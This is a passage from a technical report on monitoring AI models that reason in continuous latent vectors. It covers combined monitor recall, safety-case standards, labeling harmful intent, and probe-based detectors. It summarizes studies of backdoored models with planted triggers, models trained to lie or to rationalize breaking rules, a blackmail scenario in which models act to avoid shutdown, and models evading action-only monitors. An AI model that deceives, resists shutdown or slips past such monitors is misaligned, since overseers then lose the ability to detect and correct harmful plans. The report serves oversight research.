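| 70 unrelated to the action monitor's catches | 91 on average | 21 points |
| All 30 that the action monitor misses, plus 40 others | 100 | 30 points |

Two monitors that miss the same cases therefore add little to each other, however well each does in its own test. A weaker monitor can add more if it catches cases the other misses. For example, a monitor that caught only 25 of the 100 cases would raise the combined detection rate from 70% to 95% if all 25 were among the 30 that the action monitor misses.

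If each monitor misses 30% of harmful acts, the pair misses 9% (30% × 30%) and has 91% recall only if the misses are independent, which they probably aren't. Some harmful acts look ordinary and take little thought, which makes them hard for both monitors to catch. A developer might also use the action monitor's verdicts to label the latent-thought monitor's training data, in which case the latent-thought monitor would learn the same mistakes. OpenAI describes its layered protections as a way to depend less on any single safeguard, but they do this only to the extent that the layers fail on different cases.

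Moving the reasoning into vectors could also leave a developer with fewer separate checks. In May 2026, UK AISI examined five sources of information for overseeing AI: behavior, chain-of-thought reasoning, internal activations and circuits, memory architectures, and honesty training. Today a developer can both probe the activations and monitor the chain of thought, and each check might catch what the other misses. If the reasoning moved into the activations, both checks would draw on the same source.

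For a fair comparison, the developer should measure recall at the same overall false-positive rate, because adding a second monitor usually adds false alarms. The developer should also keep the reviewing model and its computing budget the same. Guan and colleagues found that a weak monitor gained more from extra computing time when it could read the chain of thought. A test with a small computing budget could therefore understate what the text contributes, and the same might be true of vectors.

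The marginal contribution also rises when the action monitor gets worse, so an increase isn't always good news. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's simulated sandbox tests, recent models got past an action-only monitor more often than earlier models. Developers should publish the combined recall alongside the marginal contribution.

### Three standards

"Good enough to replace CoT monitoring" can mean at least three things:

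- Parity with text monitoring at its best: the new monitor performs as well as CoT monitoring did on the models whose reasoning was easiest to monitor.
- Parity with text monitoring today: it performs as well as CoT monitoring does on current models, which write less.
- An absolute limit on risk: it keeps the expected harm below a fixed threshold, however well text monitoring does.

An invented example shows how these can conflict. All the monitors below also have access to the model's actions and have the same false-positive rate. The developer will accept an average of at most two missed attempts at data theft per year.

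| Monitor | Recall | Missed per year, if the model makes 10 attempts | Missed per year, if it makes 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text at its best | 95% | 0.5 | 50 |
| Latent thoughts | 88% | 1.2 | 120 |
| Text today | 75% | 2.5 | 250 |

The latent-thought monitor performs better than text monitoring does today but worse than text monitoring at its best. It still meets the absolute limit if the model makes 10 attempts a year. At 1,000 attempts a year, it misses the limit by a factor of 60, and text monitoring at its best would miss it too.

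Matching what chain-of-thought monitoring currently achieves is the weakest of these standards, and it will get weaker if the decline described in UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) continues. A developer could eventually meet it without improving its latent-thought monitor, by waiting for chains of thought to become less informative.

Parity with text at its best avoids that problem, but text monitoring is itself imperfect. Korbak and colleagues say that CoT monitoring lets some misbehavior go unnoticed. Parity is therefore useful for deciding whether a change of architecture would make oversight worse, but it can't establish that the new model is safe. A safety case needs the absolute limit for that, since Buhl and colleagues treat "safe enough" as meaning that a system poses no unacceptable risk. A developer could reasonably require both, to avoid giving up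 good oversight unnecessarily or mistaking the old level of oversight for safety.

### How rigorous can the argument be?

People disagree about whether anyone can make such a case well. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare AI safety cases with those in older industries, beginning with British nuclear power in 1965. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name without most of the method. In the older industries, work on a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly come after development, and the argument for releasing a model is that testers haven't found anything seriously wrong with it. They point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that flight tests without a crash would not be enough. They also warn of "paper safety", in which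 the document merely rubber-stamps a decision.

They also criticize a published framework for supporting the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. A case for a latent-thought monitor could easily have the same gap. If the monitor caught 95% of test cases, that is evidence, but the developer still has to argue that harmful cases in deployment will resemble the ones in the test.

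OpenAI moved partway toward this view in September 2026, when it proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include live monitoring with high recall and an automatic pause, and would keep automated graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning. But they cover only reinforcement learning, so they fall short of the lifelong safety case that Feakins and colleagues want. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger behind thezvi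 doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, is much more pessimistic and argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. In his view, auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while companies pushed to continue, and they would approve dangerous models. Greenblatt, an alignment researcher whom Feakins and colleagues cite, thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

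Feakins and colleagues disagree with Westover largely about whether better methods would be enough. They believe that established techniques apply to any technology, while Westover thinks the underlying science is missing. Westover's objection is especially strong for latent-thought monitors. According to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), the efficacy and limits of even many existing techniques are poorly understood. A more disciplined safety case would make it obvious that the relevance claim lacked support, but it wouldn't provide any.

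Feakins and colleagues' approach would still make developers face the problem earlier, because it asks managers to consider, before development, the risk of a new architecture that performs better but obscures its reasoning. At that point the developer can't measure a monitor's recall, because the model that would produce the vectors doesn't exist yet. But it could calculate the planned model's opaque serial depth, test monitors on smaller models of the same design, and decide in advance which results would make it stop. OpenAI already requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. A developer could apply its stopping rule at reviews like these.

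## What counts as harmful intent and how it is labeled

Measuring a monitor's recall requires first deciding which cases are harmful, and that decision can change the result more than any improvement to the monitor.

### One password, four stages

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a script that produces its sales report. The agent finds an administrator's password left by mistake in a configuration file. The agent has no permission to use administrator accounts.

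| Stage | What happens | Should the monitor flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking about a harmful topic | The agent recognizes the password and what a thief could do with it | No |
| Considering a harmful act | It weighs logging in as the administrator to finish faster | No, but it should keep a record |
| Deciding on it | It settles on logging in and plans its next steps around that | Yes |
| Doing it | It logs in | Yes, if it hasn't already |

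Suppose the developer runs this scenario 1,000 times. The agent thinks about the password in every run, considers using it in 200, and decides to use it in 30. It logs in in 25 of those 30 runs and runs out of time in the other five. A monitor that flags 27 of the 30 runs and no others has 90% recall if "harmful" means deciding to use the password, but only 13.5% if it means considering it.

Harmful intent is best labeled as starting when the agent decides to take a forbidden shortcut. In 170 runs the agent considered one and rejected it. That is good behavior, and flagging it would waste reviewers' time. Waiting until the login to apply the label would be too late if the harm is immediate, and an action monitor would detect the login anyway. Labeling the decision also fits Korbak and colleagues' description of CoT monitoring as a search for "the intent to misbehave".

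A model has harmful intent when it has decided on an act that is harmful or off limits, and the information available to it shows this. It doesn't have to carry out the act.

### Carelessness, scattered plans and excuses

An agent that confuses the administrator's password with its own can do the same damage without any harmful intent. A developer still has to prevent that damage with other safeguards, such as limited permissions. Taylor, a UK AISI researcher, notes that problems a model isn't aware of are usually much harder to catch. The definition does count recklessness as intent, such as when the agent reads a warning that the account is off limits and goes ahead. Labelers will disagree about how clear such a warning has to be, so the developer should settle the rule before the test.

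A plan can also be split across several agents. One might copy a password into shared notes, another log in with it, and a third download customer records, perhaps without any of them ever holding the whole plan. The label then applies to the combined record of all three, and the monitor should get credit for flagging any part of it in time.

Even a single model may reach a decision gradually, with no identifiable moment of choice. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint had pushed a model toward a wrong answer, though its reasoning never mentioned the hint. They removed the hint and gave the same model longer and longer portions of the original reasoning. The more reasoning it received, the more often it chose the hinted answer, usually with no jump at any one sentence. If harmful decisions also form gradually, labelers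 should label whole trajectories, because they can't identify the step at which the model decided.

Other models describe a harmful act to themselves as permitted. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a small model in behaviors such as complying with harmful requests, then gave it written principles that forbade them. As training went on, the model broke the principles more often and increasingly argued that it was following them. It once reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism.

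Howe and Carroll point out that such reasoning may accurately record how the model reached its decision. A monitor that searched the latent states for a sense of wrongdoing might find none. The label must therefore be based on the rules that applied, regardless of how the model interpreted them. If the agent with the password reasons that the company would surely want its report fixed, its decision to log in still counts as harmful intent.

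### Content or role

One could define harmful intent as a latent state that represents a harmful plan, or as one that helps cause the harmful act. A state can meet one definition without meeting the other. Macar and colleagues put four reasoning models in a scenario where they could blackmail somebody to avoid being shut down. The researchers removed one kind of sentence at a time from the models' reasoning, let the models continue, and measured how the outcomes changed. Sentences in which a model put its own survival first had almost no effect on whether it chose blackmail, while sentences that laid out a plan had more. A monitor trained to find the sentences about survival would therefore detect commentary that has little effect on the decision.

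A definition based on role alone, however, is too broad, because the state in which the agent first read the configuration file also helped cause the login. A workable definition needs both content, which identifies the act, and role, which shows that the model is going to act on that content. The relevance claim in the safety case already requires evidence about role.

That evidence is harder to get from vectors. Macar and colleagues could sample alternative sentences because a model picks its words with some randomness. Coconut's continuous thoughts involve no random choice, so researchers would have to alter the vectors directly. In text, sentences that researchers wrote had smaller and less stable effects than alternatives the model generated, and crude edits to vectors might likewise understate a thought's effect.

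A developer can test for a decision more directly, without interpreting a vector, by letting copies of the agent continue from the same point in a sandbox. The agent had probably decided to log in if 95 of 100 copies do so, and was probably still considering it if only 10 do. The copies might behave differently if they recognized the sandbox.

Harmful intent may also not be a single internal state that a monitor can find. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, argue that intent describes a system as a whole, whereas interpretability methods examine parts of its mechanism. For example, a chess program that searches through possible moves can prefer one without storing that preference in any single variable. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, think latent reasoning might resemble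 such a search, though they say it is difficult to predict this confidently without evidence. If it does, labelers could still establish intent from behavior, but a probe might have nothing consistent to detect.

### Where labels come from without text

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack the examples they need to test a deception detector, because labeling an example means making claims about a model's beliefs and goals. Harmful intent is hard to label for the same reason. Without text to read, four sources of labels remain, and each introduces its own error.

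| Source | How a case gets its label | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed behavior | Testers told the model to misbehave | The model is obeying or playing a part |
| Model organisms | Testers trained the flaw into the model | The flaw is a reflex, with no decision behind it |
| Later outcomes | Somebody saw what happened | Accidents count as intent, and failed plans as harmless |
| A paired model's text | A similar model wrote out its reasoning on the same task | The two models decide differently |

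**Instructed behavior** is the easiest to produce. In one test that Smith and colleagues examined, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. It lied, but it also wrote stage directions about its posture and gaze, as if it were writing fiction. Prompts can also change what a model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, researchers found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, so labeling the claim a lie might be wrong.

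**Model organisms** avoid the play-acting, but training changes a model's behavior and may not change its beliefs. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice, which probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were nominally lying about.

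Cooney and colleagues then built 13 model organisms whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They tested three detectors that use latent states or output probabilities, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the true-negative rate, for which chance is 0.5. The detectors' median scores were 0.81 to 0.85 when prompts told the original models to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie. Good results on instructed behavior therefore don't show that a detector works on trained behavior. For continuous thoughts, Ramjee's *Ulterior Motives* (2026) uses a model with a planted flaw and labels its reasoning by what the model does when a second trigger is added. This avoids interpreting the vectors but still tests a planted flaw.

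**Later outcomes** involve real behavior, but in the password example they would miss the five runs in which the agent decided to log in and ran out of time, and any harm that nobody noticed. The impossible coding tasks of Guan and colleagues reduce this problem, but the label is wrong if a task turns out to be possible. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about studying agents, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. They also warn that suspicious behavior outside constructed tests often has several innocent explanations.

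**A paired model** would be a twin of the latent-reasoning model that still reasons in text. Coconut's training starts from such a model, so a developer using that method would already have one. But if each model independently decided to use the password in 30% of runs, labels taken from the twin's text would be right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Pairing is therefore useful only for tasks on which both models nearly always make the same decision.

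Text labels also miss any intent that the twin doesn't write down. Smith and colleagues point out that a test built on such labels cannot distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of *verbalized* deception. Cooney and colleagues' results have a related bias. Their CoT judge scored 0.82 on the trained liars, the best of any detector, partly because they had selected models whose beliefs were readable in the chain of thought.

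### Replies to Smith and colleagues

One option is to test for lying, which *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines as stating something the model believes to be false. This is an easier target because testers don't have to establish a motive. Smith and colleagues consider this approach promising but argue that testers still have to establish what the model believes, so reflexes, roleplay and changed beliefs cause the same problems. Lie detection is also of limited use for catching theft or sabotage, because an agent can use a stolen password without asserting anything.

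*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies censored models, whose dishonesty was not created for a test, because models trained to lie may not resemble naturally dishonest ones. This is more realistic, but censorship is very different from planning a theft.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can serve as one auditing tool among many, so testers only have to show that it helps catch bad behavior. The strong hope is that it can support confident claims about what a model believes, so testers have to prove that the model holds those beliefs. This requirement is circular because proving a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, and testers can therefore use only models whose lies somebody can already detect. They conclude that the strong hope is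 well out of reach but the weak one is still plausible. A latent-thought monitor in a safety case would need the reliability of the strong hope. However, behavioral evidence, such as the sandbox replays, is more useful for intent than for beliefs when intent is defined by what a model is about to do.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) provide the most practical evidence in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings, then had GPT-5 review the candidate lies with full information about the correct answers. The review changed about 25% of the labels overall and 46% for "self-sycophancy", in which a model favors text presented as its own. They write that they find it hard to trust even their best labels. Their detectors did very well on familiar kinds of lie and much worse on new ones, and they suspect that the detectors had learned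 the surface features of each setting.

### The ceiling set by label errors

Suppose a test contains 1,000 cases labeled harmful, of which 20, or 2%, are in fact harmless. A perfect monitor flags the other 980 and scores 98%. In general,

measured recall = (1 − e) × true recall + e × m,

where e is the share of "harmful" labels that are wrong and m is the share of those mislabeled cases that the monitor flags. A score of 99.9% on this test would be a bad sign, because the monitor would have to flag at least 19 of the 20 harmless cases. It would probably have learned the labelers' mistakes.

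Correcting for labeling errors requires knowing how common they are. Suppose a monitor flags 97% of the cases labeled harmful and none of the mislabeled ones. Its true recall is about 98% if 1% of those labels are wrong, and 100% if 3% are. A developer who knows only that the error rate is between 1% and 3% can't certify 99.9% recall, however many cases the test contains.

A claim of 99.9% recall allows one miss in 1,000, so wrong labels have to be rarer than that. Current labeling methods are far less accurate. For example, the GPT-4o judge that Ramjee used to classify outputs agreed with the true labels about 92% of the time. Wrong labels cause the same problem in medicine, even though its standards of accuracy are much lower. *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations* (McHugh, Snyder and Yager, 2019) reports that misclassifying as few as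 5% of patients can invalidate estimates of a diagnostic test's performance.

Labeling errors matter much more when harm is rare. In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 trajectories are harmful. If labelers wrongly mark 0.1% of the harmless ones as harmful, they add about 100 false cases to the 100 real ones, and a perfect monitor's measured recall falls to about 50%.

Labeling harmful cases as harmless can make a monitor look better than it is. If labelers recognize only 950 of 1,000 harmful cases and the monitor catches exactly those, its measured recall is 100% but its true recall is 95%. The 50 missed cases are likely to be the subtle ones.

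Developers can raise the ceiling by having people recheck the disputed cases. In the first example, reviewers would find that all 20 apparent misses were harmless. But rechecking only the misses can raise the score and never lower it, so reviewers also need to check a sample of the cases the monitor flagged and of those labeled harmless, without knowing its verdicts. They could at least read the reasoning in a chain of thought, but for continuous thoughts they would have to rely on replays, outcomes and planted flaws, and the errors in those would set the new ceiling.

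## Probes that score latent thoughts

The simplest latent-thought monitor a developer can build from labeled cases is a probe, a small classifier that turns a latent state into a score. Developers already run probes on models that reason in text, but there have been only a few small tests of probes on continuous thoughts.

### From a vector to a flag

The developer chooses a layer and which steps to include, then runs the model on the labeled cases and saves the corresponding latent states. The steps are easy to find in models like Coconut because the number of continuous thoughts is fixed in advance for each dataset, as *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) explains.

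The standard probe is a logistic regression:

p = σ(w · z + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here z is the latent state, w is a list with one weight for each number in z, and b is a constant. The term w · z multiplies each number in z by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

A toy thought with three numbers is enough to show the arithmetic. If z = (2, 1, 0.5), w = (1, −0.5, 2) and b = −1, then

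w · z + b = 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)) = 0.82.

To train the probe, an optimizer adjusts w and b to minimize the total penalty over all labeled cases. A case with score p adds −ln p to the total if its label is "harmful" and −ln(1 − p) if it is "harmless". The toy thought adds 0.20 with the first label and 1.70 with the second. The optimizer finds the weights that best separate the two groups of vectors, whether or not the difference between them reflects intent.

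To turn a probe's scores into flags, the developer needs a threshold. For a 1% false-positive rate, the developer can score 10,000 harmless cases held out of training and set the threshold just below the 100th-highest score.

Researchers often skip this step and report AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). AUROC is a poor guide to recall when false alarms have to be rare. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) describes a deployed classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful cases at a 1% false-positive rate.

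### One score from many thoughts

A task produces many thoughts, so the developer also has to combine, or pool, their scores. The same toy probe gives these results on three successive thoughts:

| Thought | z | w · z + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 2 | (1, 2, 0) | −1 | 0.27 |
| 3 | (0, 2, −0.5) | −3 | 0.05 |

Reading only the last thought gives 0.05, averaging the third column and then applying σ gives 0.30, and taking the highest score gives 0.82. With a threshold of 0.5, only taking the highest score raises a flag.

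The choice between averaging a probe's scores and taking their maximum matters more as the reasoning gets longer, because an average dilutes a brief signal, while each additional harmless step gives a maximum another chance to raise a false alarm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found both problems at Google DeepMind with prompts of up to about a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged over the prompt missed 99% of the long prompts that contained a request for help with a cyberattack. One that took maximums missed none of them but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The selected design averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the cyberattack prompts and flagged 1.2% of the ordinary ones.

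### MoralChain

Ramjee tested whether a probe can detect bad reasoning behind good behavior in a continuous-thought model. The dataset, MoralChain, contains 12,000 short social situations, each with a moral and an immoral course of action. For each situation, GPT-4o wrote two five-step chains of reasoning, one that considers the relevant norm and one that considers deception and harm. Ramjee then trained GPT-2 on these chains using Coconut's method.

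Two planted trigger tokens, T and O, control the model. In the training data, T appeared alongside immoral reasoning. O makes the model give an immoral answer, but only if T is also present.

| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in the training data | Moral answers in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | 94.2% |
| T | Immoral | 91.7% |
| O | Moral | 93.8% |
| T and O | Immoral | 12.4% |

With T alone, the model is one token away from harmful answers but still gives moral ones over 91% of the time, so an action monitor would have almost no evidence to use. The probes were tested on distinguishing these runs from runs with no trigger. Ramjee had instead trained them to distinguish runs with both T and O from runs with O alone, where the answers differ, using a separate probe for each of the six thoughts.

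| Thought | Accuracy on the training contrast | Accuracy on T alone against no trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 96.8% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| 4 | 93.4% | 71.2% |
| 5 | 91.2% | 64.8% |
| 6 | 88.7% | 58.3% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the probes transferred well at the first thought but barely at all by the sixth. In a plot of the vectors, runs with T alone start near the runs that end in harmful answers, then drift toward those that end in harmless answers. Ramjee interprets this as planning followed by suppression, and recommends that monitors focus on early thoughts.

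Another possible explanation is that the probe only detects the trigger, T, which is present on one side of both contrasts and absent from the other. To respond correctly to O, the model only needs to keep a record that it saw T, and the first thought may hold just that record. Training the same model with an extra token that has no effect, and checking whether a probe detects that token equally well, would help to decide between the two explanations.

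Ramjee acknowledges the other limits. The study plants the flaw, uses social dilemmas rather than agents' tasks, and tests only one architecture, Coconut, on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The accuracy is also well below what a deployed monitor needs. If the errors at the first thought are split evenly between harmful and harmless runs, the probe flags about 11% of harmless runs.

### Whether the thoughts do any work

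The safety case's relevance claim requires that whatever the probe reads drives the model's behavior. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, examined this in models with up to 8 billion parameters. They first trained a linear map to predict the latent state of a written reasoning step from the continuous thought for the same step. The map raised the cosine similarity between the two by 0.61 (1 means the same direction). The continuous thoughts therefore seem to contain much of what the written steps contained.

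Then they altered the thoughts and counted how many final answers changed:

| Change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all the thoughts | 10.7% |
| Rotate an early thought toward a state that supports an answer | 21.5% |
| Nudge an early thought in the direction that favors the correct answer | 24.1% |
| Swap in the thoughts from another problem | 2.5% |
| Swap in the written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |

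Chang and colleagues conclude that the thoughts are faithful, steerable records of reasoning. The nudges show that a thought can change an answer. But the researchers calculated those nudges to have an effect, and the first and fourth rows suggest that the models usually did not need the content of their thoughts.

How much the latent thoughts matter depends heavily on the task. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing them from a small Coconut model cut accuracy on arithmetic from 35.7% to 7.7% but barely changed it on a logic test, from 98.0% to 97.8%. The paper also reports that patterns earlier researchers had read as signs of latent reasoning, such as intermediate values that can be decoded from the vectors, appeared in control models that feed no thoughts back.

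Even a large drop in accuracy after removing latent thoughts can mislead, because a model may need vectors in those positions without using their content. In the continuous model that *CALR* (2026) examines, removing or randomizing the vectors cut accuracy from 0.43 to 0.01, but replacing them with vectors from a different problem only cut it to 0.42. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that swapping Coconut thoughts between general-knowledge questions lowered accuracy by at most 3.4 points across four models, while swapping written reasoning lowered it by 19 to 50 points in the same models.

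A probe could still score well on such vectors, since they may contain plenty of information about the question. But it would be a poor monitor, because the misbehavior wouldn't depend on the vectors it reads. The arithmetic result is more encouraging and fits the idea that hard tasks force a model to use whatever reasoning space it has. A developer would have to run both the removal test and the swap test on tasks like those the monitor is meant to cover.

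### When the signal appears

Ramjee's advice to watch the early thoughts conflicts with the best study of longer reasoning, *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026). Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues used seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters that reason in text. They scored the latent states after every token to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. The scores for each task form a curve called a probe trajectory.

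The probes needed pooling to work well. Probes that read a single token had an average AUROC of 72.0%, and their scores jumped by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. Probes that kept the strongest activations so far averaged 92.5%. How a probe's score changes across tokens is also informative. In the 34 combinations of training and test data where the ordinary probe's AUROC was below 70%, a second classifier that used the trend, volatility and end point of the scores raised AUROC by 21.7 points on average.

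Predictions of harm improved gradually as the reasoning progressed, and the most useful features described where the curve ended. Predictions of mathematical mistakes barely improved after the first 5% of the reasoning. In MoralChain the signal was strongest at the start, but the trigger was in the prompt and the model then answered morally, so this may not contradict the gradual improvement in predicting harm. Until someone repeats the work on a large continuous-thought model, a monitor should score every thought.

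The hardest cases were those where the written reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful. The probes of Chrabąszcz and colleagues caught roughly 40% of these at a 5% false-positive rate, with or without the curve. These cases resemble what a latent-thought monitor would face, since the written reasoning doesn't help reveal the harmful answer.

### Probes on large models

Google uses probes in production to detect Gemini users who want help with cyberattacks. The probes that Kramár and colleagues describe read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes the user's prompt. The researchers set the threshold by weighting false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

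| Prompts | Flagged by the probe | Flagged by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless but about security, short | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary, very long | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Attacks, short | 91% | 91% |
| Attacks, very long | 97% | 94% |
| Attacks that emerge over a conversation | 74% | 86% |

The probe's weighted error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for the language model, but the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to the language model, the error was lower than with either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

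The probe performs well, but it scores what a user is asking for rather than what the model has decided to do. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, come closer to measuring the model's decision. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts to recognize statements that a model believes to be false, then used them on agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task. An agent can pursue a side task without saying anything false, so after each action the researchers added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for. They filled in "Yes" and "No" as answers and compared the probe's scores for each.

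With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent and a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps from the first harmful action onward than a language model that read only the actions. The gap is much smaller in AUROC. On one of the two benchmarks, the best AUROC across the agents tested was 98.7% for probes and 97.7% for action-only monitors. The thresholds came from the same episodes as the results, which somewhat overstates every monitor's performance.

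Hollinsworth and colleagues also improve on the poor results that Cooney and colleagues had with models trained to lie. They tested their probe on eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from the earlier study, and its AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight. A much simpler method, comparing the probabilities that the model itself gave to admitting and denying the goal, did about as well, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probe.

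These results are the strongest evidence so far that latent states provide information that actions don't, but the methods are still far from replacing text. Taylor, summarizing UK AISI's interviews with 25 experts, reports that probes are starting to enter production, but that methods for reading a model's internals are not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

### What carries over to continuous thoughts

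The formula and pooling methods also apply to continuous thoughts, because these are latent states like any other, and the probes still need little compute. Asking the model a question afterward also works, provided the model still answers in words. But in the main tests on Qwen3.5-397B, the probe read the answer after the earlier reasoning had been removed. The result is evidence that the model's states reflect what it has already done, but a monitor must detect a plan beforehand to stop a harmful act.

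There is no reason to expect a probe fitted to one model's states at word positions to work on another model's continuous thoughts, so the developer has to train a new one, and suitable data are harder to get than for text. With text, a researcher can run a transcript written by one model through a second model and collect the second model's latent states. Nearly all of the training data in *Telling FIBS* came from such reused text, and accuracy was still rising when the data ran out. Chrabąszcz and colleagues likewise found that existing datasets pasted into a template worked almost as well for training as the model's own reasoning (an AUROC of 95.9% against 97.2% for one 14-billion-parameter model).

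Continuous thoughts can't be taken from another model, because one model's vectors aren't meaningful in another. The model under test has to produce every thought itself, including the harmful ones, and each must be labeled using replays, outcomes or planted flaws. Even reasoning in text can be scarce, appearing in only 5.5% of the transcripts in *Telling FIBS*.

Gemini's two-stage arrangement doesn't carry over either, because its second stage, like OpenAI's reviewer models, relies on text.

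### Topic, style or intent

A probe learns whatever separates its training labels, so it may detect a topic such as network security instead of intent. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes for five models on broad collections of harmful and harmless requests, where their AUROC was at least 0.996. On 70 pairs of harmful and legitimate requests that share a topic, such as deploying malware and analyzing it for an authorized investigation, AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. With their thresholds unchanged, the probes flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in these pairs and 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

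Training the probe on matched pairs restored the distinction in all three models where Schwarz tried it. The latent states already contained the information, but the probe could fit the original labels without using it.

Style can also mislead probes. *Position* (2026) reports that published deception probes often fired on sarcasm, on actors rehearsing a deceptive line and on translations of deceptive lines. More varied training data can help. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), adding four writing styles to the training data produced probes that also worked on new styles. However, a single probe may be the wrong goal. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) estimates that matching probes to particular types of deception could improve AUROC by 0.108, compared with 0.032 for the best universal probe. Continuous thoughts can still carry the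 topic, the difficulty of the task or, as perhaps in MoralChain, a trigger, even though they have no wording.

A probe meant to detect harm can also end up tracking whether the model will refuse. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared 38 methods of reading harm from the latent states of 15 models. At the end of the user's request, probes did about as well as classifiers that saw only the text. Just before the reply, one method detected 44% of harmful prompts, while the models' own refusals caught 32% at the same false-alarm rate. Mishra and colleagues then looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. A measure of harm in the prompt should give both models similar scores, but each model's score tended to match whether that model refused.

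That would be a dangerous fault in a monitor for intent. In the password example, a probe that responds to refusal would give its highest scores to the 170 runs in which the agent rejected the idea, and fail to flag the 30 in which it decided to log in. A developer should therefore train the probe to distinguish those 30 runs from the 170, since they share a topic and differ in the decision. The developer should also train a text classifier on the same labels, using only the prompt and the actions up to that point. If the probe doesn't outperform this classifier, reading the latent thoughts hasn't improved detection.

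## Models that translate latent thoughts into words

If a model reasons in continuous thoughts, reviewers need something other than a probe to produce text they can read, because a probe's score doesn't show what the model was thinking. The main candidate is a verbalizer, a model trained to describe a latent state in words. Another, much simpler method needs no training.

### Reading a thought as if it were a word

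A model that reasons in continuous thoughts doesn't convert them into token probabilities, but researchers can do so with a method called the logit lens. It converts one latent state into a list of single tokens ranked by probability. Hao and colleagues used it to find an intermediate value in one of Coconut's thoughts.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried the lens on models trained with Coconut and a related method, CODI, which trains a model's latent reasoning to match its own written reasoning. They used more than 1,000 arithmetic problems. In one, the model has to work out how long somebody spends on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top tokens across the Coconut model's successive thoughts include 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two subtotals and the answer.

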